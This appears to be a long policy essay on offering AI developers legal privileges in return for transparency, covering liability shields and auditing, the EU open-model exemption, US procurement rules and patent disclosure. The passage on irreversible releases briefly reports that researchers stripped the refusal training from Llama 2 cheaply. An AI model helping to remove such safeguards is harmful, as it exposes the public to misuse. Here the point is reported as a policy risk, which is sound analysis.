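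Many developers might instead want protection from most legal liability. Ball told a reporter that a federal "liability standard" providing this protection would be the easiest proposal for the industry to unite behind.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, argue for more national uniformity and for rules that both parties have helped write. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Industry, civil society and labor groups have all opposed the draft, according to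 the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The sponsors released the text on June 4, 2026 to collect comments before formally introducing a bill. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes it as a discussion draft. Any final version would also have to pass the Senate.

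### How much an audit can establish

A court should give a certificate only as much weight as the audit behind it deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance and describes the first as the best of current practice. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. According to the paper, neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet.

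It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither level seems sufficient to justify immunity. A developer could mislead its auditor, obtain a certificate and have a lawsuit dismissed before the victim's lawyers saw the records exposing the deception. Ball's exception for deceit helps only if a victim can get those records. A presumption is safer because the plaintiff can still gather evidence and challenge the certificate.

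Auditors also need extensive access to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. It suggests that a few members of the audit team could inspect the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Even when an audit is accurate, the paper warns that some of its conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, as companies modify their models and the software around them. It recommends that findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Under Ball's annual audits, by contrast, a developer might still have protection in November for a model that its verifier last examined in January.

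Proposals differ on whether to certify companies or specific models. Ball prefers to certify companies because they update their models almost weekly, while their general practices change more slowly. The California Senate committee had SB 813 amended so that verifiers would certify specific models and applications. A certificate for one model is more useful to a hospital choosing a dosing tool, but it needs frequent renewal. A company's certificate lasts longer, but a well-run company can still release a dangerous product.

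### Auditors who depend on their clients

The verifier's independence matters more when a legal privilege is at stake. If a verifier refused to certify the developer in the earlier example, the developer would lose legal protection worth $80 million, and the verifier would probably lose the client. California forbids IVOs to accept fees that depend on the result of an assessment, but a developer can still hire a different IVO the next year.

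The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to undergo regular environmental audits, and the factories chose and paid their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the state's pollution regulator that tested an alternative and showed how badly this arrangement can fail.

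The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and followed them for two years. One group kept the usual system. For the other, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters reduced theirs the most.

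The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A pollution reading is also easier to check than an AI safety assessment. Two engineers can measure the same chimney and compare results, but two competent teams may test a model for dangerous capabilities in different ways and honestly disagree. A regulator would therefore find it harder to prove that an AI auditor had been lenient, so how auditors are chosen and paid matters even more.

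Under the SB 813 program and the Great American AI Act draft, developers hire their own verifiers. Ball sees this as an advantage because verifiers that compete for clients may invent cheaper and better methods. The Gujarat results suggest that they may compete on leniency instead. Legislators could keep some of the benefit of competition by having verifiers compete for licenses on the quality of their methods. The regulator would then assign the verifiers to developers and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute. *Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't propose this, but it calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and it recommends a national body to oversee the auditors.

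### The SAFETY Act precedent

The United States already limits liability for some products that have passed an outside review. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, terrorism insurance collapsed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Companies that made security products also feared ruinous lawsuits if their products failed to stop an attack. Congress responded in 2002 with the SAFETY Act.

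A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which considers whether its product or service is effective and whether the company would probably withhold it without liability protection. An approved company must carry as much liability insurance as the department requires. After a terrorist attack, the company can't owe more than that amount, and victims can't collect punitive damages.

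The Act also offers a higher level of protection to a company that shows its product performs as intended, meets its specifications and is safe to use. A court then presumes that the company has a complete defense, which victims can overcome only by proving that the company committed fraud or willful misconduct when it applied.

The department has approved hundreds of products and services, from explosives detectors to stadium security programs. This is good evidence that companies will submit to a demanding review in return for protection from lawsuits. The Act also improves on the AI proposals because government officials decide on each application, so companies can't shop for a lenient verifier, and because the insurance requirement leaves some money for victims. A similar insurance requirement for AI would give Reyes at least part of her $2 million.

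However, the Act would be hard to copy directly. Its approvals generally last at least five years, and a company has to go back to the department before it significantly changes a product. That is reasonable for a metal detector, but a developer that updates its model every week would need a much faster process.

Courts have also said almost nothing about how well the protection works. It applies only after the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined that an attack was an act of terrorism, and no secretary appears to have done so. The Act came closest to a test after the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert. MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel the gunman fired from, sued more than 1,000 victims, asking federal courts to rule that the Act barred their claims because the department had approved MGM's security contractor. MGM settled with the victims for up to $800 million before any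 court had decided whether the Act protected it.

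## Lighter regulation in return for releasing a model

A developer can also open its model to outside scrutiny by releasing the weights. In return, the EU's AI Act exempts the developers of many open models from some of its documentation duties. This exemption has applied since August 2025, while most of the American trades are still proposals.

### What the exemption waives

The duties fall on companies that put a "general-purpose" model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. A model with only a billion parameters can reach that level.

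| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
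| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The documentation for regulators covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers share it only when regulators request it, so the public would not have seen it anyway. Companies that build on open models lose more, because they no longer have a right to learn where the training data came from and how the provider selected it.

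Open models still need a copyright policy and a training summary because publishing weights doesn't necessarily reveal what a developer trained on or whether it respected copyright. The European Commission's *Recital 104* gives this reason, and adds that openness alone does not excuse a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The extra duties for these models are meant to manage that risk, which publishing the weights does not reduce.

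This trade costs injured people less than a liability shield does. If a French hospital used an open dosing tool that gave a patient ten times the correct dose, the exemption would not affect her right to sue. (A separate EU directive on defective products does exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.)

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the exemption. The European Commission's *Article 53* page shows no change to the documentation waiver, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the waiver for EU representatives.

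### Conditions on the license and on charging

To qualify, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The license can require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on similar terms. It can't restrict the model to research or require companies with many users to get a separate license.

The developer must also publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and usage. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and whatever someone needs to build it into a product.

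A developer that charges for the model loses the exemption, and the guidelines define charging broadly. To keep the exemption, a developer can't give universities a free license while selling one to businesses, make users buy support, or offer the model only on its own website with paid advertising. It also can't collect users' personal data in return for access, except as strictly necessary for the model's security. But it can sell optional services, including a premium version with more features, as long as the released model remains free and works without them. A company can therefore give away the weights and earn money by running the model for customers who don't want to buy the hardware.

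The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they fill a gap that *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) pointed out a month before they appeared. The Act doesn't define a free and open-source license, so a company could claim the exemption while giving little of value to others, a practice known as "open-washing". The paper argues that this undermines the implicit bargain. The guidelines rule out the most restrictive licenses, but a developer can still comply while publishing very little about how it made the model.

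### Three licenses compared

The Apache 2.0 license almost certainly qualifies. It lets anyone use, change, share and sell the licensed work, mainly on condition that they keep the legal notices and mark any files they changed. Apache 2.0 covered 223 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

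Meta's Llama license does not qualify because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate license, which Meta can refuse. The clause affects very few companies, but the guidelines list this kind of threshold as disqualifying. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would not have qualified under any license, because training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

It is doubtful whether the license for BLOOM, a language model from the research collaboration BigScience, qualifies for lighter regulation. The license allows commercial use and redistribution but forbids a list of uses, including giving medical advice. The guidelines say in one place that a license should not restrict use beyond terms such as requiring credit, but in another they allow restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the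 restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. A ban on exploiting children would surely meet that test. The ban on medical advice is harder to defend, since it covers a leaflet on hay fever as well as a tool that sets drug doses. BigScience released BLOOM in 2022, and providers of models that old have until August 2027 to comply, so the question may not come up soon.

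Some developers also publish rules of use outside the license. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but has a separate usage policy, which the model cards don't mention. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad grant of rights is incompatible with such restrictions. If they are right, the policy shouldn't disqualify Alibaba from the exemption, but it also wouldn't prevent anyone from misusing the models.

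### Whether the exemption has led anyone to release a model

A developer that qualifies for the exemption doesn't have to write the documents. It also doesn't have to apply for the exemption or announce that it is using it, so it is hard to tell which developers rely on it.

The best available evidence is indirect. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than four million project descriptions on Hugging Face, along with discussions and records of changes. Only about 1,500 items mentioned the AI Act. Most of the relevant descriptions said who was responsible for compliance, and some said that the Act didn't apply because the model was not general-purpose. The paper also cites an earlier finding that only 37.8% of models on the site declare a license in machine-readable form, so many publishers may not have checked whether they qualify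 for lighter regulation.

None of this shows that the exemption changed any developer's decision about whether to release a model. BigScience and Meta published their models before the Act existed, so developers have other reasons for releasing them, such as attracting users and outside contributors.

The exemption is also probably too small to persuade a company that expects to sell access to its model. If the documents and an EU representative would cost €500,000, and release would cost €20 million in lost sales, the exemption would offset only a fortieth of the loss. It could matter to a university or a startup that expected little revenue from its model. It doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so it gives developers no reason to open the models that outsiders may most want to examine.

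### What the weights reveal and what they leave out

A model card reports the tests its developer chose to run. With the model's weights, a hospital pharmacist could test a dosing tool on thousands of invented patients with weak kidneys, and other researchers could repeat the test on the same version a year later. They could also study the model's internal workings, which no written description fully captures. For a similar reason, some patent applicants must deposit biological samples. *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) reports that the EU is testing Chinese open-weight models to assess their capabilities and limits.

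Users can adapt a released model as well as test it. The hospital could train the tool further on its own records without sending them to the developer. A small company could make a version for a language the developer ignored.

But people can learn little from the weights about how the developer made the model. The Model Openness Framework, which Matt White of the Linux Foundation and colleagues published in 2024, sorts models into three classes. The lowest requires the weights and architecture, test results, a model card and a description of the data. The middle class adds the code used for training and testing, and the highest adds the training data itself. A model could qualify for the EU exemption without reaching the lowest class, because the exemption doesn't require test results.

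inno3's *Open Source and AI* makes a similar criticism of the Act, whose definition guarantees neither access to the training data nor the practical ability to reproduce the model. A stricter test would have its own cost. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted a definition for AI that also requires training code and detailed information about the data. *MusGO* (2025), a framework for rating the openness of music models, relays the objection that such requirements may exclude models that still contribute something useful. The same is true of a legal privilege. If the EU demanded full training data, many developers that now publish weights would no longer qualify, often because they have no right to share the data.

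Voluntary documents don't reliably fill the gap. Chae and colleagues found that nearly all of the 500 models had some kind of card and about three quarters included safety information, but the safety sections often warned only that a model might produce harmful content, without describing the tests or the failures found. The cards also rarely disclosed when a developer had trained its model on another model's outputs, so users couldn't tell where its tendency to refuse requests came from. More popular models did not have better documentation. The EU exempts open models partly because they are already transparent, but these cards suggest that regulators and users lose information they can't easily recover from the weights.

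### Releases that can't be undone

The main objection to rewarding release is that the developer can't reverse it. If a hosted model turns out to help people make weapons, its developer can change it or shut it down. Once the weights are public, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them and can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to Meta's Llama 2 chat models on one graphics processor for less than $200.

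The AI Act does little to control an open model after its release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand that a provider recall a model, but the provider can't retrieve copies from other people's computers. If the Commission discovered after the release that the model poses a systemic risk, the provider would lose the exemption and have to protect the model from theft, which is pointless when the weights are already public. Someone who removes the safeguards probably doesn't take on a provider's duties, because under the guidelines a person who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only by using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

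Developers can prohibit harmful uses in their licenses, but as Chae and colleagues point out, they often have no practical way to detect what people do with the weights.

Users, however, may want a release to be permanent. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide in June 2026. A European company that had built its product on downloaded weights would not face that risk. The article also reports that the company Lindy cut the cost of running its AI by about 95% when it switched from Anthropic's Claude to an open Chinese model, and that the Estonian company Floxy saved about 92% with a similar change. These are only two companies, and some of the saving may come from using a smaller or more efficient model. Still, open weights let several companies compete to run the same model, which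 should keep prices down.

Whether the benefits of releasing a model justify the risk depends mostly on what people can already download. A model that is no better than existing open ones gives a criminal little new help, while researchers and small companies can still learn from it and build on it. A much more capable model might let many people do something dangerous for the first time, and its release couldn't be undone. The EU therefore seems right to withhold lighter regulation from the most capable models. But it doesn't forbid their release, and its cutoff of 10²⁵ training operations is crude. As training methods improve, developers can make more dangerous models with less computing power, so the Commission will have to revise the threshold or designate such models before their developers publish them.

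### Delay, escrow and restricted access

A government could also reward a developer that releases its model after a delay. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily in 2019, when it published smaller versions of its language model GPT-2 and waited nine months to release the largest. A delay gives researchers time to look for dangers and makes release much cheaper for the developer. If a model would earn €90 million in its first year and €10 million afterwards, releasing it immediately might cost the developer €100 million, while releasing it after a year would cost only €10 million. A privilege worth €15 million would then be enough to persuade the developer. However, outsiders would be studying a model that its developer may already have replaced, and the delay makes the release safer only if the government can cancel the release when testers find something dangerous.

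With escrow, the developer deposits the weights with an independent custodian, who hands them over only if a specified event occurs. Businesses already use escrow for software they depend on, in case the supplier goes bankrupt. A hospital could get the dosing tool's weights if the developer shut down, and a court could order tests on the exact version that injured a patient, even if the developer had since updated it. The custodian would have to check that each deposit was complete and ran, and protect it from theft. But researchers would learn nothing from the deposit until one of those events happened.

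Restricted access is better for research than public release. Approved outsiders could test a model on secure computers, examine its internal workings and perhaps retrain it, but could not take the weights away. They could do most of what they would do with a public model, and the developer could still withdraw the model. Small companies would gain much less, because they could not build products on it. A developer that controlled admission could also keep out its critics.

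The Commission already has the power to evaluate general-purpose models, whether or not the developer has released them. Regulators can therefore test a closed model without offering its developer a privilege, but they could offer one to developers that give independent researchers similar access.

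## Government contracts in return for disclosure

Governments buy AI for their hospitals, tax offices and armed forces, and they can refuse to buy from developers that keep test results secret. The legal privilege they offer in return for disclosure is eligibility for government contracts. Unlike a liability shield or a copyright exemption, this privilege takes no rights away from patients or authors. If a government hospital had bought the tool that injured Reyes, she could generally still sue the developer.

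### How a tender becomes a disclosure rule

Suppose the US Department of Veterans Affairs wants a dosing tool. In its tender, it asks each vendor how often the tool makes serious errors for patients with weak kidneys. The winning vendor certifies a rate of 0.1%, and the contract makes the accuracy of that figure a condition of payment. If the vendor's own tests showed 2%, the department could end the contract.

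The Justice Department could also sue under the False Claims Act, which makes a company that knowingly deceives the government pay up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false invoice. If the government had paid $10 million for a worthless tool, the vendor could owe $30 million plus penalties. An employee who knew about the 2% figure could bring the suit on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

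The false statement must be material, meaning roughly that it would tend to influence the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that a requirement is not automatically material because the contract calls it material. If an agency knows about a violation and keeps paying in full, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that overlooks violations of its disclosure terms therefore makes those terms harder to enforce later.

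### What American agencies ask for

Two memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the main rules. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-22, covers AI in general. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), or M-26-04, covers large language models and carries out President Trump's order that agencies buy only truthful and ideologically neutral models. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

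The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, added its own clause on October 19, 2026.

| What the vendor provides | Rule | When |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy, model or system card, user guides and a way to report bad outputs | M-26-04 | In every purchase of a language model |
| System prompts, content filters, bias tests and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators | M-26-04 | If the agency decides it needs more |
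| Description of its testing, and access for the agency's own tests | M-25-22 | During the contract |
| Information for an impact assessment | M-25-22 | If the AI could seriously affect people's rights or safety |
| Notice of a change that materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers less accurate | GSA clause | Within 7 days |
| Notice of a material violation of the clause | GSA clause | Within 72 hours |

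A large developer can meet the first requirement mostly with documents it already publishes. Agencies may request more, but M-26-04 tells them to focus those requests on truthfulness and neutrality. An agency could ask how a model's instructions handle disputed political questions, but the memo gives it little reason to ask about kidney patients. Hickok (2026) criticizes M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

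M-25-22 is more useful for safety because it requires contracts to let agencies test a product regularly. The agency must use its own data, which the vendor should not see, so the vendor can't tune the product to the test. An agency without the staff to run these tests could ask for a certificate from an independent verification organization.

The GSA clause lets the government run automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness, and suspend a model at any time. If the government terminates the contract for cause, the clause limits what the contractor owes for decommissioning the system to 25% of the order (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

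The clause also has a small reward for openness. Contractors don't have to pass down its rules on foreign control for a "fully open" model, meaning one whose developer has published the architecture, weights, code and data. A model with only public weights doesn't qualify. This test is much stricter than the EU's. The reward is useful mainly to companies that build on foreign models.

### Who reads the answers

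None of these rules requires anyone to publish the documents that vendors give to the agency buying the product. An early draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have barred the government from disclosing confidential documents unless the law required it. A journalist can file a freedom of information request, but the US statute exempts confidential commercial information.

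The public learns more about the agencies than about the vendors. A companion OMB memo requires agencies to publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year, as the National Law Review explains. Reyes might learn from the list that her hospital used a dosing tool, but not how often the tool had failed in testing.

Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a central government department must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. The record names the supplier and describes the tool's purpose, data and risks. The department is responsible for publishing the record and has to get the information from its supplier.

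The standard became mandatory for departments in February 2024. By January 2025 there were only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). A department that publishes nothing faces no penalty, and neither does its supplier. Under the American rules, by contrast, a vendor that lies can face a fraud suit, but the public never sees its statement.

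### Software vendors' security attestations

The US government has tried a similar exchange with software companies. In 2020 it learned that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software, which many agencies used. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order on software security, and the Office of Management and Budget later told agencies to use only software whose producers had attested that they followed secure practices.

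The final form, from March 2024, had four main statements for a company's chief executive or a delegate to sign. The company had to protect the systems it used to build its software, try to maintain trusted sources of code, keep records of where components came from, and check for vulnerabilities. A knowingly false statement could be a crime. A company that fell short could submit a plan to fix the gaps, and one that didn't want to vouch for itself could use an approved outside assessor. Producers of critical software had until June 2024, and others until September.

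Companies sent the forms to agencies or uploaded them to a government repository that the public couldn't read. The forms contained almost no evidence, so an agency knew only that a company claimed to follow the practices. There seems to be no public count of the filings and no study of whether the software became safer.

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, President Biden ordered a stronger version, under which vendors would submit supporting evidence, officials would check a sample, and the government would publish the results by company. President Trump removed those provisions in June, before they took effect. In January 2026, OMB withdrew the original requirement, arguing that the process was unproven and burdensome and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies can still ask for the form.

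OMB's criticism is plausible, but the cancelled provisions would have produced some of the missing proof. Without them, a careless company could file the same form as a careful one.

### Cybersecurity at defense contractors

The Pentagon has better evidence of what happens when contractors certify themselves. Since the end of 2017, companies that handle its sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements, but for years it accepted most companies' claims of compliance without checking them. In 2019 its inspector general examined a small group of contractors and found basic failures, including weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication.

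The department then made contractors report a score, from −203 to a perfect 110. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported 104 in January 2021. Eighteen months later, its consultant told the company that the true score was −142. MORSECORP corrected its score only in June 2023, three months after it received a federal subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case that a whistleblower had started.

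MORSECORP may have been an extreme case, but low scores were common. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors, conducted for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services, 87% had scores below 70. CyberSheath had an interest in finding low scores, though the contractors reported their own.

The Pentagon responded in 2019 by announcing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program. Many contractors would need an outside assessment every three years to stay eligible for contracts. The department estimated that about 76,600 companies would need one, and that a small company would pay roughly $105,000 per cycle, not counting the cost of the security measures.

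The first phase of the Pentagon's CMMC cybersecurity requirements began in November 2025 and requires only self-assessments. The second phase was due to make outside assessments widely mandatory on November 10, 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it in July. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that, according to government research, the rule would have driven many businesses out of defense work.

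There were also far too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reports about 100 and cites experts who say the program needs thousands. At full scale, each assessor would have had to complete about 255 assessments a year.

More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to a Pentagon request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many came from the contractors that would have paid for the assessments. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) covers the short- and medium-term reforms that a task force outlined in October.

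For now, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and some evaluations by its own staff. It has gone back to a system much like the one that failed, seven years after announcing a replacement. A government that wanted outside audits from every AI vendor could face a worse shortage of auditors, because AI auditing doesn't yet have an agreed checklist like the 110 items used in defense audits. It would do better to start with the few vendors whose products could do the most harm.

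### How much leverage the government has

Federal purchases are probably a small part of a leading developer's business. *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson et al., 2024) found about $675 million committed to the federal AI contracts it identified in August 2023. If annual spending has since reached ten times that figure, or $6.75 billion, and one developer receives a fifth of it, that developer would earn $1.35 billion. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, so even under these generous assumptions, the government would account for less than 3% of revenue at a company of that size.

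A single contract might still justify some disclosure. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At a profit margin of 30%, a developer would earn $60 million from a $200 million contract. In the earlier example, disclosure cost the developer $55 million, of which $40 million came from rivals' gains. If the developer had to publish its documents, it would therefore gain only $5 million by accepting the contract. If only the agency saw them, disclosure would cost at most $15 million and the developer would gain at least $45 million, but outsiders would learn almost nothing.

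The government may have more leverage than its share of developers' revenue suggests. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year of their chatbots for $1, so they evidently wanted something other than immediate income, such as federal workers who were used to their products or a reputation for security. The government also has much more leverage over a startup that sells mainly to public agencies. But a developer that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract and lose 3% of its revenue, and its private customers would then get none of the information.

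### Small vendors and exceptions

Compliance costs take up a larger share of a small contract than of a large one. If a vendor spends $500,000 on documents, lawyers and testing access, that is 25% of a $2 million contract but only 0.25% of a $200 million one. OneGov, GSA's program for negotiating government-wide software deals, had no direct agreement with a small business until October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

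As under the RISE Act, small vendors that build on another company's model may lack the information they must disclose. The contractors' association PSC (2026) said GSA's draft rules for passing duties down to open-weight developers were unworkable. GSA then limited these duties to subcontractors that handle government data. This makes the clause easier to comply with, but a developer that only supplies weights may have no duties to the agency.

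The rules also have large gaps where the government most wants a product. Neither OMB memo covers purchases for national security systems. M-25-22 exempts common commercial software with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text, and M-26-04 requires agencies to update existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Agencies can also waive the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, although they must publish the waiver and their reasons. An official who urgently wants a popular model has little reason to delay the purchase to get a better model card.

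### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can use the same buying power for purposes unrelated to transparency. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, after the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep its products out of other contractors' defense work. President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to do so, which suggests they could not easily replace it.

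The designation could cost Anthropic far more than its own contract, because defense contractors are also its customers. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2 to 1, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

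Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that GSA released its first draft clause soon after the breakup. The draft gave the government a license to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. M-26-04 requires vendors to hand over their acceptable use policies, so an agency would have collected a document describing limits that the contract barred the vendor from enforcing. GSA narrowed the license in its June revision, but the final clause still overrides any conflicting vendor policy, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

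The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every developer has that ability, and M-26-04 lets agencies ask how a vendor uses system prompts, filters and further training to influence its models. After this ruling, a developer might worry that a frank answer could help the government exclude it.

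## Whether patent disclosure transmits knowledge

Every trade described so far depends on someone learning from what the developer discloses. Economists have tested that assumption most thoroughly for patents. For more than two centuries, governments have granted exclusive rights in exchange for technical descriptions, and the US patent office alone has published over ten million of them.

Under the enablement rule in US law, a patent must describe the invention in "full, clear, concise and exact terms", so that a person skilled in the field could make and use it. A patent on a new antibiotic must contain enough detail for a trained chemist to produce the drug without undue experimentation. It doesn't have to include a beginner's explanation of chemistry or a way to make the drug cheaply.

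The patent examiner usually judges this without building anything. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a law professor with a doctorate in physics, wrote in IPWatchdog that she would feel comfortable making that judgment for only a tiny number of inventions. Examiners told her they prefer to focus on whether an invention is new.

Many legal scholars doubt that the disclosure rule achieves much. Benjamin Roin argued in 2005 that patent disclosures "play an insignificant role in promoting R&D spillovers", which are the benefits that others get from a company's research.

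Skeptics point to vague drafting and to the risk of triple damages for knowing infringement, which discourages people from reading patents. They also point out that some knowledge is hard to write down, such as a technician's feel for when a reaction is going wrong. And they expect inventors to keep a valuable process secret if they can, so patents would mainly describe what competitors could have learned from the product itself.

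Vague drafting, unwritten know-how and the fear of damages limit how far published information spreads. A second question is whether the offer of a patent draws out information that would otherwise have stayed secret, and a third is whether the exclusive right does more good than harm. People often treat these questions as one, though the answers can differ. Thousands of engineers might learn from a patent on a new hinge, but if any of them could have copied the hinge after taking one apart, the government granted up to 20 years of exclusive rights in return for very little extra information.

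### Whether published information spreads

A patent normally gives an inventor an exclusive right in exchange for publishing a description of the invention. If invention by others in that field then rises or falls, a researcher can't easily tell whether the exclusive right or the publication caused the change.

*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) studies a case in which only access to patents changed. Before the Internet, anyone who wanted to search complete US patents had to visit the patent office near Washington, hire an agent or use one of a few designated libraries. By 1975 there were 20 of these libraries, mostly in the Northeast and Midwest. The patent office then set out to have at least one in every state, and reached that goal in 1997. Patents were equally enforceable everywhere, so a new library made patents easier for local inventors to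 read without changing what they could legally copy.

The study compared the areas around 45 new patent libraries with the areas around 267 similar libraries in the same states, which held other government documents. In the five years after a patent library opened, inventors within 15 miles filed about 3.2 more successful patent applications per 100,000 people each year than the comparison predicted, an increase of 18%. Other comparison groups gave increases between 8% and 20%. One of the strictest tests, which compared places that already had a patent library with places that got one later, gave an increase of 13%.

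People seem to have learned from the documents, since the increase was largest in chemistry, where a patent typically shows the exact structure of a molecule. In a separate survey by the economist Dietmar Harhoff, inventors in chemistry estimated that reading patents saved them 25 hours, while those in electrical engineering estimated only 3.

Furman and colleagues also looked for words that had appeared in patents elsewhere in the country but never in patents from the library's own area. Patents that introduced these words to the area made up 56% of the increase, or almost 80% including later patents that reused them. Patents with words that no US patent had used before did not become more common. The libraries seem to have helped inventors build on ideas from other parts of the country, with no clear effect on the most original work.

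The drug company Pfizer had a similar experience with the antibiotic Zithromax. Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds and was close to abandoning the project in 1980 when its chemists, reading at the patent office, found a molecule with the properties they wanted, patented by the Yugoslav company Pliva. Within six months of Pliva's publication, Pfizer filed a patent on a slightly modified version, and the two companies later reached a licensing agreement. Zithromax's annual sales peaked at $2 billion. Furman and colleagues chose this story because it turned out well, so it illustrates how patents can transmit knowledge but not how often they do.

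The main weakness of the library study is that libraries had to apply to join the program. A librarian who saw a local boom coming might have applied just before it began. However, patenting followed the same trend in both groups before the openings, and some librarians gave reasons unrelated to local industry, such as the annual training session in Washington. Such a coincidence across dozens of places seems unlikely.

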